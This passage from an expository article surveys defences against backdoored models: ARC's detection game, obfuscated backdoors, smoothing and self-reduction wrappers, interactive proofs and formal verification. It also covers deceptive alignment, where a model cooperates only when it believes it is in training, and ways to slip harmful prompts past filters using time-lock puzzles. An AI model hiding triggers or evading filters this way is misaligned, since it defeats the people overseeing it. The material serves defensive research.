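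The defender can win by predicting what the original model would have answered. She collects m − 1 random inputs, labels them with the model she was given, and uses them to predict the label of the input she has to judge. A classical result guarantees an error rate of at most d/m if the labels come from one model in F. The labels may come from M̃, but M̃ differs from M so rarely that a small sample will usually contain no input on which they disagree. With m ≈ 1/(5ε), the chance that it contains one is at most a fifth. She repeats the prediction many times on fresh samples and takes a majority vote, which makes the risk from contaminated samples negligible. If the vote disagrees with the model's output, she rejects the input.

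This works only if m is large enough to learn from (well above d) and small enough to miss the backdoor (below about 1/ε). Both conditions can hold when dε is small. Defence is as hard as learning in the sense that both depend on d in the same way, since the number of examples needed to learn to a given accuracy grows in proportion to d.

The attacker's side of the proof uses d inputs that F can label in every possible way. The attacker assigns probability ε to each of d − 1 inputs and the remaining probability to the last. It picks M's labels on the d − 1 inputs at random and, if x\* is among them, reverses its label. The result is still a random labelling, so it shows no sign of tampering.

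The defender needs only black-box access for this method, since she uses just labelled samples and the model's output on one input. The upper limit applies even to defenders who read the weights, so inspection could reduce the worst-case chance of losing by at most a factor of about 30.

However, the prediction method behind the theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also define efficient defence, which requires the method to run in polynomial time and ε to be smaller than some polynomial threshold. Any class with an efficient learning algorithm is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm for the same vote.

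### Defence by reading the structure

Some classes allow a much faster defence. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, going left or right each time, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Suppose D is uniform and M reads only the first of 40 bits. The referee draws x\*, and the attacker wants to reverse the output there while changing the output on at most one input in ten billion.

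Let k be the number of different bits that M̃ checks on the way to x\*'s leaf. Any input that agrees with x\* on those k bits and on the first bit gets the same output as x\* from both trees, so its output is reversed too. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(k+1) of all inputs. For this fraction to be at most 10⁻¹⁰, k must be at least 33. The defender follows her input down the tree and counts the checks, finding one in the honest tree and at least 33 in the backdoored tree.

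For trees with up to s leaves, the rule is to reject if

2^−k ≤ δ/s

A false alarm occurs only if a random input lands in one of these rare leaves. There are at most s of them, each with probability at most δ/s, so the probability of a false alarm is at most δ. For the same reason, x\* almost always lands in a common leaf of M. If ε is below δ²/s², x\* must then land in a rare leaf of M̃, by the argument from the example, and the defender catches it. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, she rejects any input that goes through 17 or more checks.

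This defence needs no samples and takes about as long as running the tree once, which no learning algorithm can match. But decision trees don't prove that defence is possible where learning isn't. Nobody seems to know whether an efficient algorithm can learn decision trees from uniformly random examples, and efficient algorithms exist for learners who can choose their own queries. A defender with black-box access could use one of those, so inspecting a tree saves time but isn't necessary.

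Christiano and colleagues prove a strict gap, but in an idealised setting where every program can consult a public table of perfectly random bits. Each model in their class reads its own part of the table. Any two models disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid M̃ and the defender can accept everything, yet no efficient algorithm can learn the class. To make the game less trivial, they let each model store one exception, an input at which a stored bit replaces the bit from the table. The attacker can then insert a backdoor by making x\* the exception. A defender who reads the model finds the exception immediately, but one who sees only outputs cannot detect it, because a reversed random bit looks like any other random bit.

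Inspection is necessary in that case, but the class is contrived. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar gap exists without the random table if one-way functions exist. They have no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

### When the model is obfuscated

The third result concerns polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions exist and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than chance, even if the backdoor changes only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. This is worse for the defender than the undetectable backdoors in the loan classifier, because here the defender has the trigger and still can't recognize it.

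The attacker starts from a pseudorandom function, a circuit C with a secret key K whose output bits look random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers know how to "puncture" such a key at a chosen input. The punctured key gives the correct output everywhere else but leaves the output at x\* looking like a fair coin toss. The attacker uses three ingredients:

- M is the obfuscated version of C with the full key K.
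- M̃ is the obfuscated version of a circuit that uses the punctured key for every input except x\*, where it outputs a stored bit, the opposite of C's output.
- A third circuit, which appears only in the proof, is the same as M̃ except that its stored bit is correct.

The third circuit computes the same function as M, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third circuit and M̃ differ only in the stored bit. To tell them apart, the defender would have to know which bit is correct, and the punctured key does not reveal it. Since she can't distinguish either M or M̃ from the third circuit, she can't distinguish them from each other.

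A defender with unlimited computing power would still win by relearning, because ε is far below 1/d. The only obstacle is computing time, and white-box access to the finished circuit does not remove it.

Tricks that use no cryptography can also mislead an inspector. The decision-tree defence extends naturally to formulas, where the defender looks at each gate and raises an alarm if its inputs form a pattern that random data would rarely produce. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which Christiano and colleagues describe. The original formula is "xₙ₋₁ and xₙ". The backdoored one adds "or all of x₁ to xₙ₋₁", which changes the output only when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. Written that way, the added part is true on one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the check would catch it. But Read rewrote the formula so that on random inputs every gate receives every possible pattern at least one time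 in eight, and the check then finds nothing unusual. The check might still work if the defender first rewrote the formula herself.

### Watching the training

A defender who had the original key could easily catch the obfuscated backdoor by computing C's output at x\* and comparing it with the model's. ARC therefore suggested a variant of the game in which the defender also sees a record of the attacker's computation. For a trained network, the corresponding record is the training process.

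Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, proposes monitoring training and recording each new structure as it forms in the weights. If somebody could obfuscate the weights adversarially, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The record becomes "advice" for a method that estimates the model's behaviour, including how often it would fail catastrophically. The advice should include every fact the model learns, so that a harmful plan could not depend on something missing from the estimate. Winer believes that probes need such monitoring to hold up against an adversary.

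None of this has been proved yet. Winer admits that this part of the agenda contains "a lot of half-baked thoughts" and that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. ARC also has no complete account of what counts as structure or how to encode it. The obfuscation theorem doesn't show that monitoring would be enough either. In that construction, the record is useful because the attacker starts with a readable program and then scrambles it. Gradient descent may never produce a readable version, and then every snapshot the observer has would be equally hard to interpret.

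Monitoring also requires access to the training process, which a bank that buys a finished classifier doesn't have, and monitoring would not expose the random-feature backdoor.

### Does gradient descent obfuscate?

ARC is interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of being in training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. Hilton (2024), in a talk also called *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, observed that current training methods are good at optimising average performance but give no good worst-case guarantees. In the analogy, M is a fully cooperative model, M̃ is the deceptive one, and the training process takes the place of the human attacker.

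ARC thinks it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more formal reason for optimism. Suppose an attacker installs a backdoor only by labelling training examples, so those labels are the model's only source of information about the rule for what counts as a trigger. If the resulting model responds correctly to new triggers and new harmless inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

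Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a sum with 16 secret weights, which is very hard to learn by gradient descent. Both sides' models scored about 50% on new lists. The attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

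This is fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning on labels does not produce cryptographically hidden backdoors. But the argument doesn't apply to deceptive alignment, where nobody has the labelled examples of triggers that the defender needs, and the training data would contain no examples of the bad behaviour. It also doesn't cover backdoors inserted through the random numbers used in training or through direct changes to the weights.

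However, ARC points out that most trained networks remain largely unreadable to researchers. A network could therefore be informally obfuscated without meeting any cryptographic definition, and an inspector with limited time might do no better against it than against a cryptographically obfuscated one. Read's formula makes this more plausible, since it hides a rare case using only ordinary logic gates.

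Relearning is a doubtful way around the problem. ARC argues that ε should be small compared with 1/d for a deceptive model, because training would expose and remove frequent bad behaviour. The theorem gives a defence when ε is that small, but its proof needs a trigger drawn at random from D, and a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. Retraining from scratch could also reproduce the deception, and the copies would then agree with the original on the trigger input, where the defender needs them to differ.

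A defence like counting the checks in a decision tree does not have this weakness, because it examines how the model reached its output and doesn't rely on a second round of learning. Christiano and colleagues hope to find a similar method that recognises the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training, but they have very few examples of such defences for any class of models.

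## Guarantees from wrapping the model instead of inspecting it

In ARC's game, the defender has to judge a model as she receives it. A bank can instead wrap its classifier in a small program that sends the classifier altered copies of each application and computes the decision from the outputs. The bank may then be able to prove things about the combined system without knowing anything about the classifier's weights. Some wrappers provide adversarial guarantees, so these guarantees don't always require looking inside the model. The value of such a guarantee depends on which inputs it covers and what the bank has to assume.

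### Averaging over noise

In randomized smoothing, the wrapper adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. Let M be any classifier, and let z be a list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, one for each number in the input. The smoothed classifier is

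G(x) = the class c for which Pr [M(x + z) = c] is largest

Suppose that M gives the most common class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Then G gives the same answer on every input within a distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33. With p₁ = 0.99, p₂ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

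The guarantee holds because an attacker who changes the input by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so M's answers on the old cloud limit what its answers on the new one can be. With only two classes, the worst case is that all the copies in the minority class lie on the side the attacker moves towards. The majority class then keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of the change and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves the majority class with at least 91% of the copies. At length 1.16 its share could fall to 50%, and beyond that the other class could win.

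The proof holds for any M, even one that is huge, badly trained or malicious. The bank has to estimate p₁ by sampling, as in any ordinary test, but it draws the noise itself, so there is no distribution shift. A distributional measurement on noisy copies of x becomes an adversarial guarantee for all inputs near x.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R can't be improved with this information alone, because for any change longer than R, some classifier exists with the same p₁ and p₂ for which the change alters G's answer. Certifying a larger radius requires more facts about M, which the bank might get from M's weights.

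### How far the certificates reach

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted an image as a success only if G labelled it correctly and the certificate reached the stated radius.

| Radius | Images labelled correctly and certified | A change of about this length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 1,000 pixels by 4 brightness levels out of 255 |
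| 1.0 | 37% | 1,000 pixels by 8 levels |
| 2.0 | 19% | 1,000 pixels by 16 levels |
| 3.0 | 12% | 1,000 pixels by 24 levels |

These are small changes. Altering every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by one level, which hardly anyone would notice, already produces a total distance of about 1.5.

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. As σ rose from 0.25 to 1, the share of unaltered images that G labelled correctly fell from 67% to 44%. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p₁ is α^(1/n), the same formula as for a clean test record, where α is the accepted risk of a false certificate. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, which is about 0.95 when σ = 0.25. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that, at this noise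 level, several methods certify about 96% of images of handwritten digits at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.

Each ImageNet certificate took 100,000 runs of the model and 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 images in the standard evaluation set would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Answering without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can prevent an answer by changing the image to make the vote close.

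The model must also work well on noisy inputs, or p₁ will be low and the certificates will be small. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that, on the small images of CIFAR-10, one older method certified 12.8% of images with an ordinary model and 60.4% with a model trained on noisy images. (That comparison measures distance differently, by adding up the absolute changes.) A buyer who can't retrain the model can put a noise-removing model in front of it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with an image generator and an off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier.

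The Laplace-bridged method certifies more images than standard smoothing and is nearly ten times faster. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the model around the input. This normally requires the model's gradients, so part of the speedup seems to depend on white-box access. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) measured certificates for a newer family of networks. Its best CIFAR-10 model had an average certified radius of 1.18 and certified 80% of images at a radius of 8/255, which allows an attacker to change only one colour value by eight levels or several values by less.

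For language models, distance is usually the number of tokens an attacker replaces. Chen and colleagues smoothed safety detectors, models that judge whether a prompt is harmful, by randomly replacing tokens. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the average certified radius on harmful prompts was 2.02 tokens. For one built on Llama-3-8B, it was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could alter only a suffix. Both radii are well short of the twenty-token suffixes they used in their attacks.

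A certificate of this kind applies to G, not to M, so it no longer holds if an engineer removes the wrapper to save computing time. The certificate guarantees only that G's answer stays the same near x, and that answer may be wrong.

### Noise against a planted backdoor

Noise seems a natural defence against the loan classifier's signature backdoor, because changing a few bits of a signature makes it invalid. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a version for models that output a score between −1 and 1. The bank averages the scores of many noisy copies of each application. For any model at all, however malicious, the averaged scores of two inputs then differ by at most

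(e√2/σ) × the distance between them ≈ (3.84/σ) × the distance between them

To keep any trigger from moving a score by more than 0.25, the bank must set the noise level to about 15 times the length of the change the trigger makes. A trigger can still flip the decision on an application whose score is close to the cut-off.

Averaging also blurs real differences between applicants. If L is the fastest rate at which the correct score changes with the input, and d is the number of input values, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d. This second bound holds only if the inputs are spread uniformly over some region and the correct score changes smoothly. The first bound needs neither assumption, so the bank can rely on it when adding noise and measure the loss of accuracy on held-out data.

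This defence fails if Snoogle knows σ, because it can then build a backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much more than σ. It can also protect the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the verifier still recognises it in a noisy copy. The theorem remains true, but it doesn't cover changes that large. To cover them, the bank might need to add so much noise that the classifier becomes useless for honest applicants too. Keeping σ secret would probably help only a little, since Snoogle can measure how much noise its own model tolerates. A large change does give the bank a better chance of detecting it by other means.

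*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a different weakness of smoothing. Snoogle could corrupt the model's answers on everything close to one target, for example by making it reject a particular person and anyone with nearly identical details. Nearly all the noisy copies of that person's application would then get the same wrong answer, so smoothing would certify it. The overall error rate would hardly change, because few applicants would be affected.

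### Removing a backdoor without finding it

To avoid corrupted neighbourhoods, a wrapper can query the model far away from the input in question and work out the answer from there. This idea, called random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s. Goldwasser and colleagues explain it with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, where numbers wrap around after n − 1. P is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the wrapper picks a random number u and asks P for three results:

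x + u, then y − u, then the sum of those two answers

With n = 1,000, x = 370, y = 850 and u = 600, the correct answers are 970, 250 and 220, the last of which is 370 + 850 modulo 1,000. P gets all three right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the wrapper repeats this with 101 random values of u and takes the majority answer, its error rate falls to about 1%. This works even if P is wrong about 370 + 850 itself.

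A malicious programmer would choose which sums P gets wrong. She could make P wrong on every sum that begins with 370. These are only a tiny share of all sums, but the wrapper's first query would then always get a wrong answer. Each query from a secure wrapper, taken alone, must therefore look like a random draw from the distribution on which the model is accurate.

Many models have low average error, and an attacker plants a backdoor by maliciously picking one of them. In their 2024 definition of security, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require the wrapper's output to be essentially the same whichever of these models it receives, so that Snoogle gains no influence by choosing the model. Unlike in ARC's game, the attacker may choose the input but not the distribution.

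They achieve this for three families of learning tasks. In each, δ is the largest error the bank will accept in a numerical answer.

| The correct answers are close to | Condition on the delivered model | Guarantee after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A "τ-heavy" yes/no function of n bits | Error rate at most (τ/12)² | A new model whose error rate can be brought close to four times that bound |
| A linear function of n numbers | Within δ/(20n) of the correct answer on most inputs | Within δ of a fixed clean answer on every input |
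| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | Error smaller than δ by a factor of order (nd²)^d, on all but a share of at most 1/(20d) of inputs | Within δ of a fixed clean answer on every input |

The last two guarantees can fail, but the probability of failure becomes negligible as the wrapper repeats its calculation. All three guarantees assume that inputs are distributed uniformly over a known set, which must also be bounded and convex for the numerical tasks.

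For a linear function, the wrapper picks two random points on a straight line with the input x. Each point by itself is uniformly distributed, so the model is probably accurate at both. The wrapper extends the line through the model's two answers to estimate the value at x, repeats this many times and takes the median. This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, the number of values in the input. But the random points tend to be far from x, so small errors grow by a factor of 20n, which is 2,000 when n is 100. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the growth to about n^0.9 if the noise in the correct labels is harmless, using some labelled samples to measure and subtract any bias the attacker introduced.

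The method for yes/no functions uses the fact that any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether a certain group of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in size, as in some shallow decision trees. If the delivered model is accurate enough, each of its weights differs from the true one by at most τ/3. For example, if τ = 0.3, weights with a true size of at least 0.3 have a size of at least 0.2 in the model, and weights that should be zero have a size of at most 0.1. A known algorithm finds the large weights by querying the model. The wrapper keeps only the list of parities, which is the same for every sufficiently accurate model, and re-estimates their weights from the bank's own data.

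The accuracy condition is strict. No weight of a yes/no function exceeds 1, so (τ/12)² is at most 1/144, and the theorem cannot cover a classifier that is wrong more than 0.7% of the time. It would not cover the tax-fraud classifier with 90% accuracy that Goldwasser and colleagues use to introduce the problem.

Their clearest example of repair being faster than training a new model involves functions such as decision trees of depth log₂ n, where n is the number of input bits. The repair runs in polynomial time, while the best known methods for learning these functions from random examples take longer than polynomial time. With 1,024 input bits, however, the condition requires an error rate below about one in 38 million. By the rule of three, the bank would need more than 100 million tests without an error to confirm that rate.

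Repairing a model more efficiently than relearning it requires some structure in the task. If the correct labels are completely random, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest, so repair requires about as much data as learning from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a repair method that works for every input distribution cannot in general be faster than relearning. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. The bank can test the model's accuracy, but it often has to accept the assumption about the task without testing it.

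### Checking each answer

A bank that can't repair a model might still check its answers one at a time. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The essential property is soundness, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines as follows. For every false claim x and every possible prover,

Pr [the verifier accepts x] ≤ δ

The probability here covers only the verifier's random choices, and the prover may have unlimited computing power. If a false claim passes each round of questions with probability at most one half, whatever happened in earlier rounds, it passes all of twenty rounds with probability less than one in a million.

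*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit et al., 2024) applies this idea to trained models. A self-proving model proves to a fixed verification algorithm that its answers are right. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), soundness must hold against every prover, while the model's rate of convincing the verifier is averaged over a distribution of inputs. The user therefore gets an adversarial guarantee against accepting wrong answers, but only a distributional guarantee of getting answers that the verifier accepts. A backdoor could make the model fail to produce a proof, but it couldn't get a false answer accepted with probability above the soundness error δ.

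Computing a greatest common divisor is a simple example of such a check. Suppose a model is given 1,071 and 462 and outputs 21 as their greatest common divisor, along with the coefficients −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any common divisor of 1,071 and 462 must divide the left-hand side of this equation, so it also divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. This proves the answer correct even if the model has a backdoor or guessed luckily. The verifier doesn't need the model's weights, and the check works however many possible inputs there are.

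*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on verifiers designed by hand. Designing one requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a way to check it, which exist for many mathematical problems but not for predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan.

A second language model can replace the verifier, but the theorem then no longer applies because that model makes mistakes. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested this setup by measuring whether accepted answers were right more often than rejected ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the difference shrank sharply and the checker's verdicts were close to chance.

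### Filters outside the model

Developers often surround a language model with filters that block harmful-looking prompts or answers. This kind of wrapper has to recognise harm in general, without a proof from the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that doing so can be computationally impossible.

The main result concerns prompt filters that run significantly faster than the model they protect. If a filter must let ordinary prompts through, and those prompts are varied enough to leave room for a hidden message, then for some language models and harmful prompts, no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve. An attacker puts a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has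 time to solve but the filter does not, then hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks innocent.

A filter with as much computing time as the model would escape this argument. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone who has the computing power to run such a filter might as well use it in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter is safe. They also prove that the problem can remain for any polynomial-time filter if the model cooperates with the attacker, either through a shared secret key, assuming one-way functions exist, or through the attacker's use of the model's public key, assuming public-key encryption exists.

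Filtering the answers has a similar limit. Again assuming time-lock puzzles, for any language model there is another, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The standard of harm is part of the construction, and the filter cannot measure it directly. The result is therefore relevant where harm is hard to judge from the text, such as a business plan with an indirect discriminatory effect, and does not apply to answers whose danger is easy to recognise.

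Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety and that black-box access will not suffice. This is broader than their theorems, which show that some models defeat every filter of a given kind. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main result may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that existing models have this weakness.

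The theorems also don't show that access to the weights would be enough. An inspector might recognise a puzzle-solving routine inside the model, much as she could recognise a signature verifier, but an attacker could try to obfuscate the routine. The verifier for a self-proving model avoids this problem because it can reject every answer that comes without a valid proof. But a prompt filter that rejected everything it couldn't prove harmless would block most ordinary prompts.

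## Proving properties from the weights

Randomized smoothing and the other wrappers treat the classifier as a black box, so their guarantees apply to the wrapped system. An inspector with white-box access can try to prove properties of the model itself, because a network is a long but explicit formula made of additions, multiplications and simple functions such as ReLU. Researchers have proved both adversarial and distributional guarantees this way, mostly for models much smaller than modern language models.

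### Bounding all inputs at once

Take a very small network with one input:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

Suppose the inspector wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. This is an adversarial guarantee over infinitely many inputs. Queries alone can't establish it, because an unknown function could have a spike between any two points she tries. She can rule out such spikes if she has the formula.

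The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and highest possible value for each part of the network in turn:

- x lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

This is correct but too loose to prove the property. The true range is 0 to 1, because f rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. An output of 2 would require x = 2 in the first term and x ≤ 1 in the second. The method doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x.

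The inspector can fix this by splitting the range at x = 1 and keeping the expressions in x instead of replacing them with intervals. For x up to 1, the second term is zero and f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1. For x above 1, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together, the two halves give the true range of 0 to 1. Splitting alone is not enough, because plain intervals on the right half still give 0 to 2.

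Branch-and-bound verifiers automate this. The verifier computes bounds for a region of inputs and stops there if they prove the property. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem, either by dividing the input range or by treating one ReLU's positive and negative cases separately, and repeats this on each part. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a single linear function on that region and the bounds can be exact. With enough time the verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample, but n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

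Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Many verifiers enclose each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2 and at least α(x − 1), for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line gives f(x) ≥ x − x/2 ≥ 0. The lower line gives f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1), which can reach 2 if α = 0 but is always 1 if α = 1. With α = 1, the verifier therefore gets the exact range without splitting. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, and splitting becomes necessary again.

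### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that splits ReLUs into cases only when it has to. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A property of such a network specifies a range for each of its five inputs and what the network must or must not advise within those ranges.

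ACAS Xu is now one of the easier tests at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. The latest round was in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The solve rates below are from the 2025 round (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A problem counts as solved if the verifier finds either a proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit. The 2025 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch-and-bound with straight-line bounds whose slopes it optimises.

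| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifiers | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
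| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Two other verifiers also solved every ACAS Xu problem. There were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its problems the attacker can change only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but in their problems the attacker can change every colour value by one brightness level out of 255. Their solve rate is low partly because the organisers of that test had removed the problems that a simple method could prove and those where an attack had found a counterexample.

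A proof about an image classifier covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so the inspector needs a new proof for each image. The proofs for controllers cover every state within stated bounds, which is much closer to what a user wants, but those networks have at most six inputs.

Black-box search can do well with five inputs, but it is already unreliable with 30. One entrant, SobolBox, used only this kind of search. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds and declares the property true if it finds no violation. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, the organisers penalised one of its answers. On 1,080 sentence-classification problems with 30 inputs each, they penalised 403, under a rule that allowed for tiny rounding errors in counterexamples. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 without a penalty.

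The verifiers that read the weights also made mistakes. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for each of 50 test problems, but two other tools claimed proofs for 12 and 18 of those problems. Whether these claims counted as errors depended on the rounding allowance, because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. A property proved for exact arithmetic may therefore fail by a tiny margin on the computer that runs the model. As a longer-term goal, Kaulen and colleagues propose requiring solvers to output their proofs so that others can check them.

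### Proving an accuracy figure

A distributional guarantee requires the inspector to prove a bound on an average over all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. The idea is that someone who knows how a model works should need less computation to prove that it works.

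Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models, whose average accuracy over all possible lists was 99.92%. They wanted to prove statements of the form

Pr [M is correct on x] ≥ b, for x drawn uniformly from all lists

Each proof consists of a program that computes b from the weights and a mathematical argument that the program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. The length of a proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

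The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million lists of four numbers and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and needs only black-box access. But it would be infeasible for lists of 20 numbers, because there are about 10³⁶ of them.

To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues had to find out how the models work. The models use attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the numbers in the list. The researchers found that increasing a number by one multiplies its weight in the average by about 3.4. The model then copies the number that dominates the average, which is usually the largest, almost regardless of the order of the list.

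The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. Consider the list 10, 50, 30, 20. Suppose the model answers 50 for every list that ends in 20, contains only 50s, 20s and 10s, and has at least one 50. Suppose it also does so when 30s replace the 10s. The original list produces a blend of these cases, and because the correct answer is ahead in each case, it is also ahead in the blend. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. This takes about four million times less computation than brute force and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

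Even shorter proofs avoid looping over all combinations of three numbers. For example, the program can treat all the numbers well below the maximum as one case and assume the worst about them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ ≈ 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ ≈ 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the correction for shared variables | 2²¹ ≈ 2 million | 34.9% |

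The correction in the last row addresses the same problem that arises with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). If two parts of a model depend on a shared variable and the program finds the worst case of each part separately, it may use a different value of the variable for each, which can't happen when the model runs. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the part of one term that depends only on the shared variable into the other term before finding the worst cases. This doubles the proven accuracy, and the program takes about as long to run.

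Random testing would give a better figure with little effort. If one of these models made 8 mistakes on 10,000 random lists, the tester could be 95% confident that its accuracy was above 99.8%. The cubic proof's bound, however, is certain. The proof also identifies particular lists on which the model can't fail, which gives an adversarial guarantee for those lists. But it leaves nearly 5% of lists unaccounted for, so it can't rule out rare failures.

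### Why noise spoils short proofs

The shortest proofs replace the weights with a simplified version that captures the known mechanism. The matrix that determines how much attention each number gets is very close to such a simplification, with a main component about 620 times the size of the next one. But the remainder isn't zero, and because nobody understands it, the proof must assume that it takes whatever form harms accuracy most.

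This assumption is far too pessimistic. Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms, each of size 0.01, feed into one sum. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is around 1. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the total is 100. The proof must allow for 100 unless it shows that the terms cancel, and the obvious way to show that is to add them all up, which makes the proof long again.

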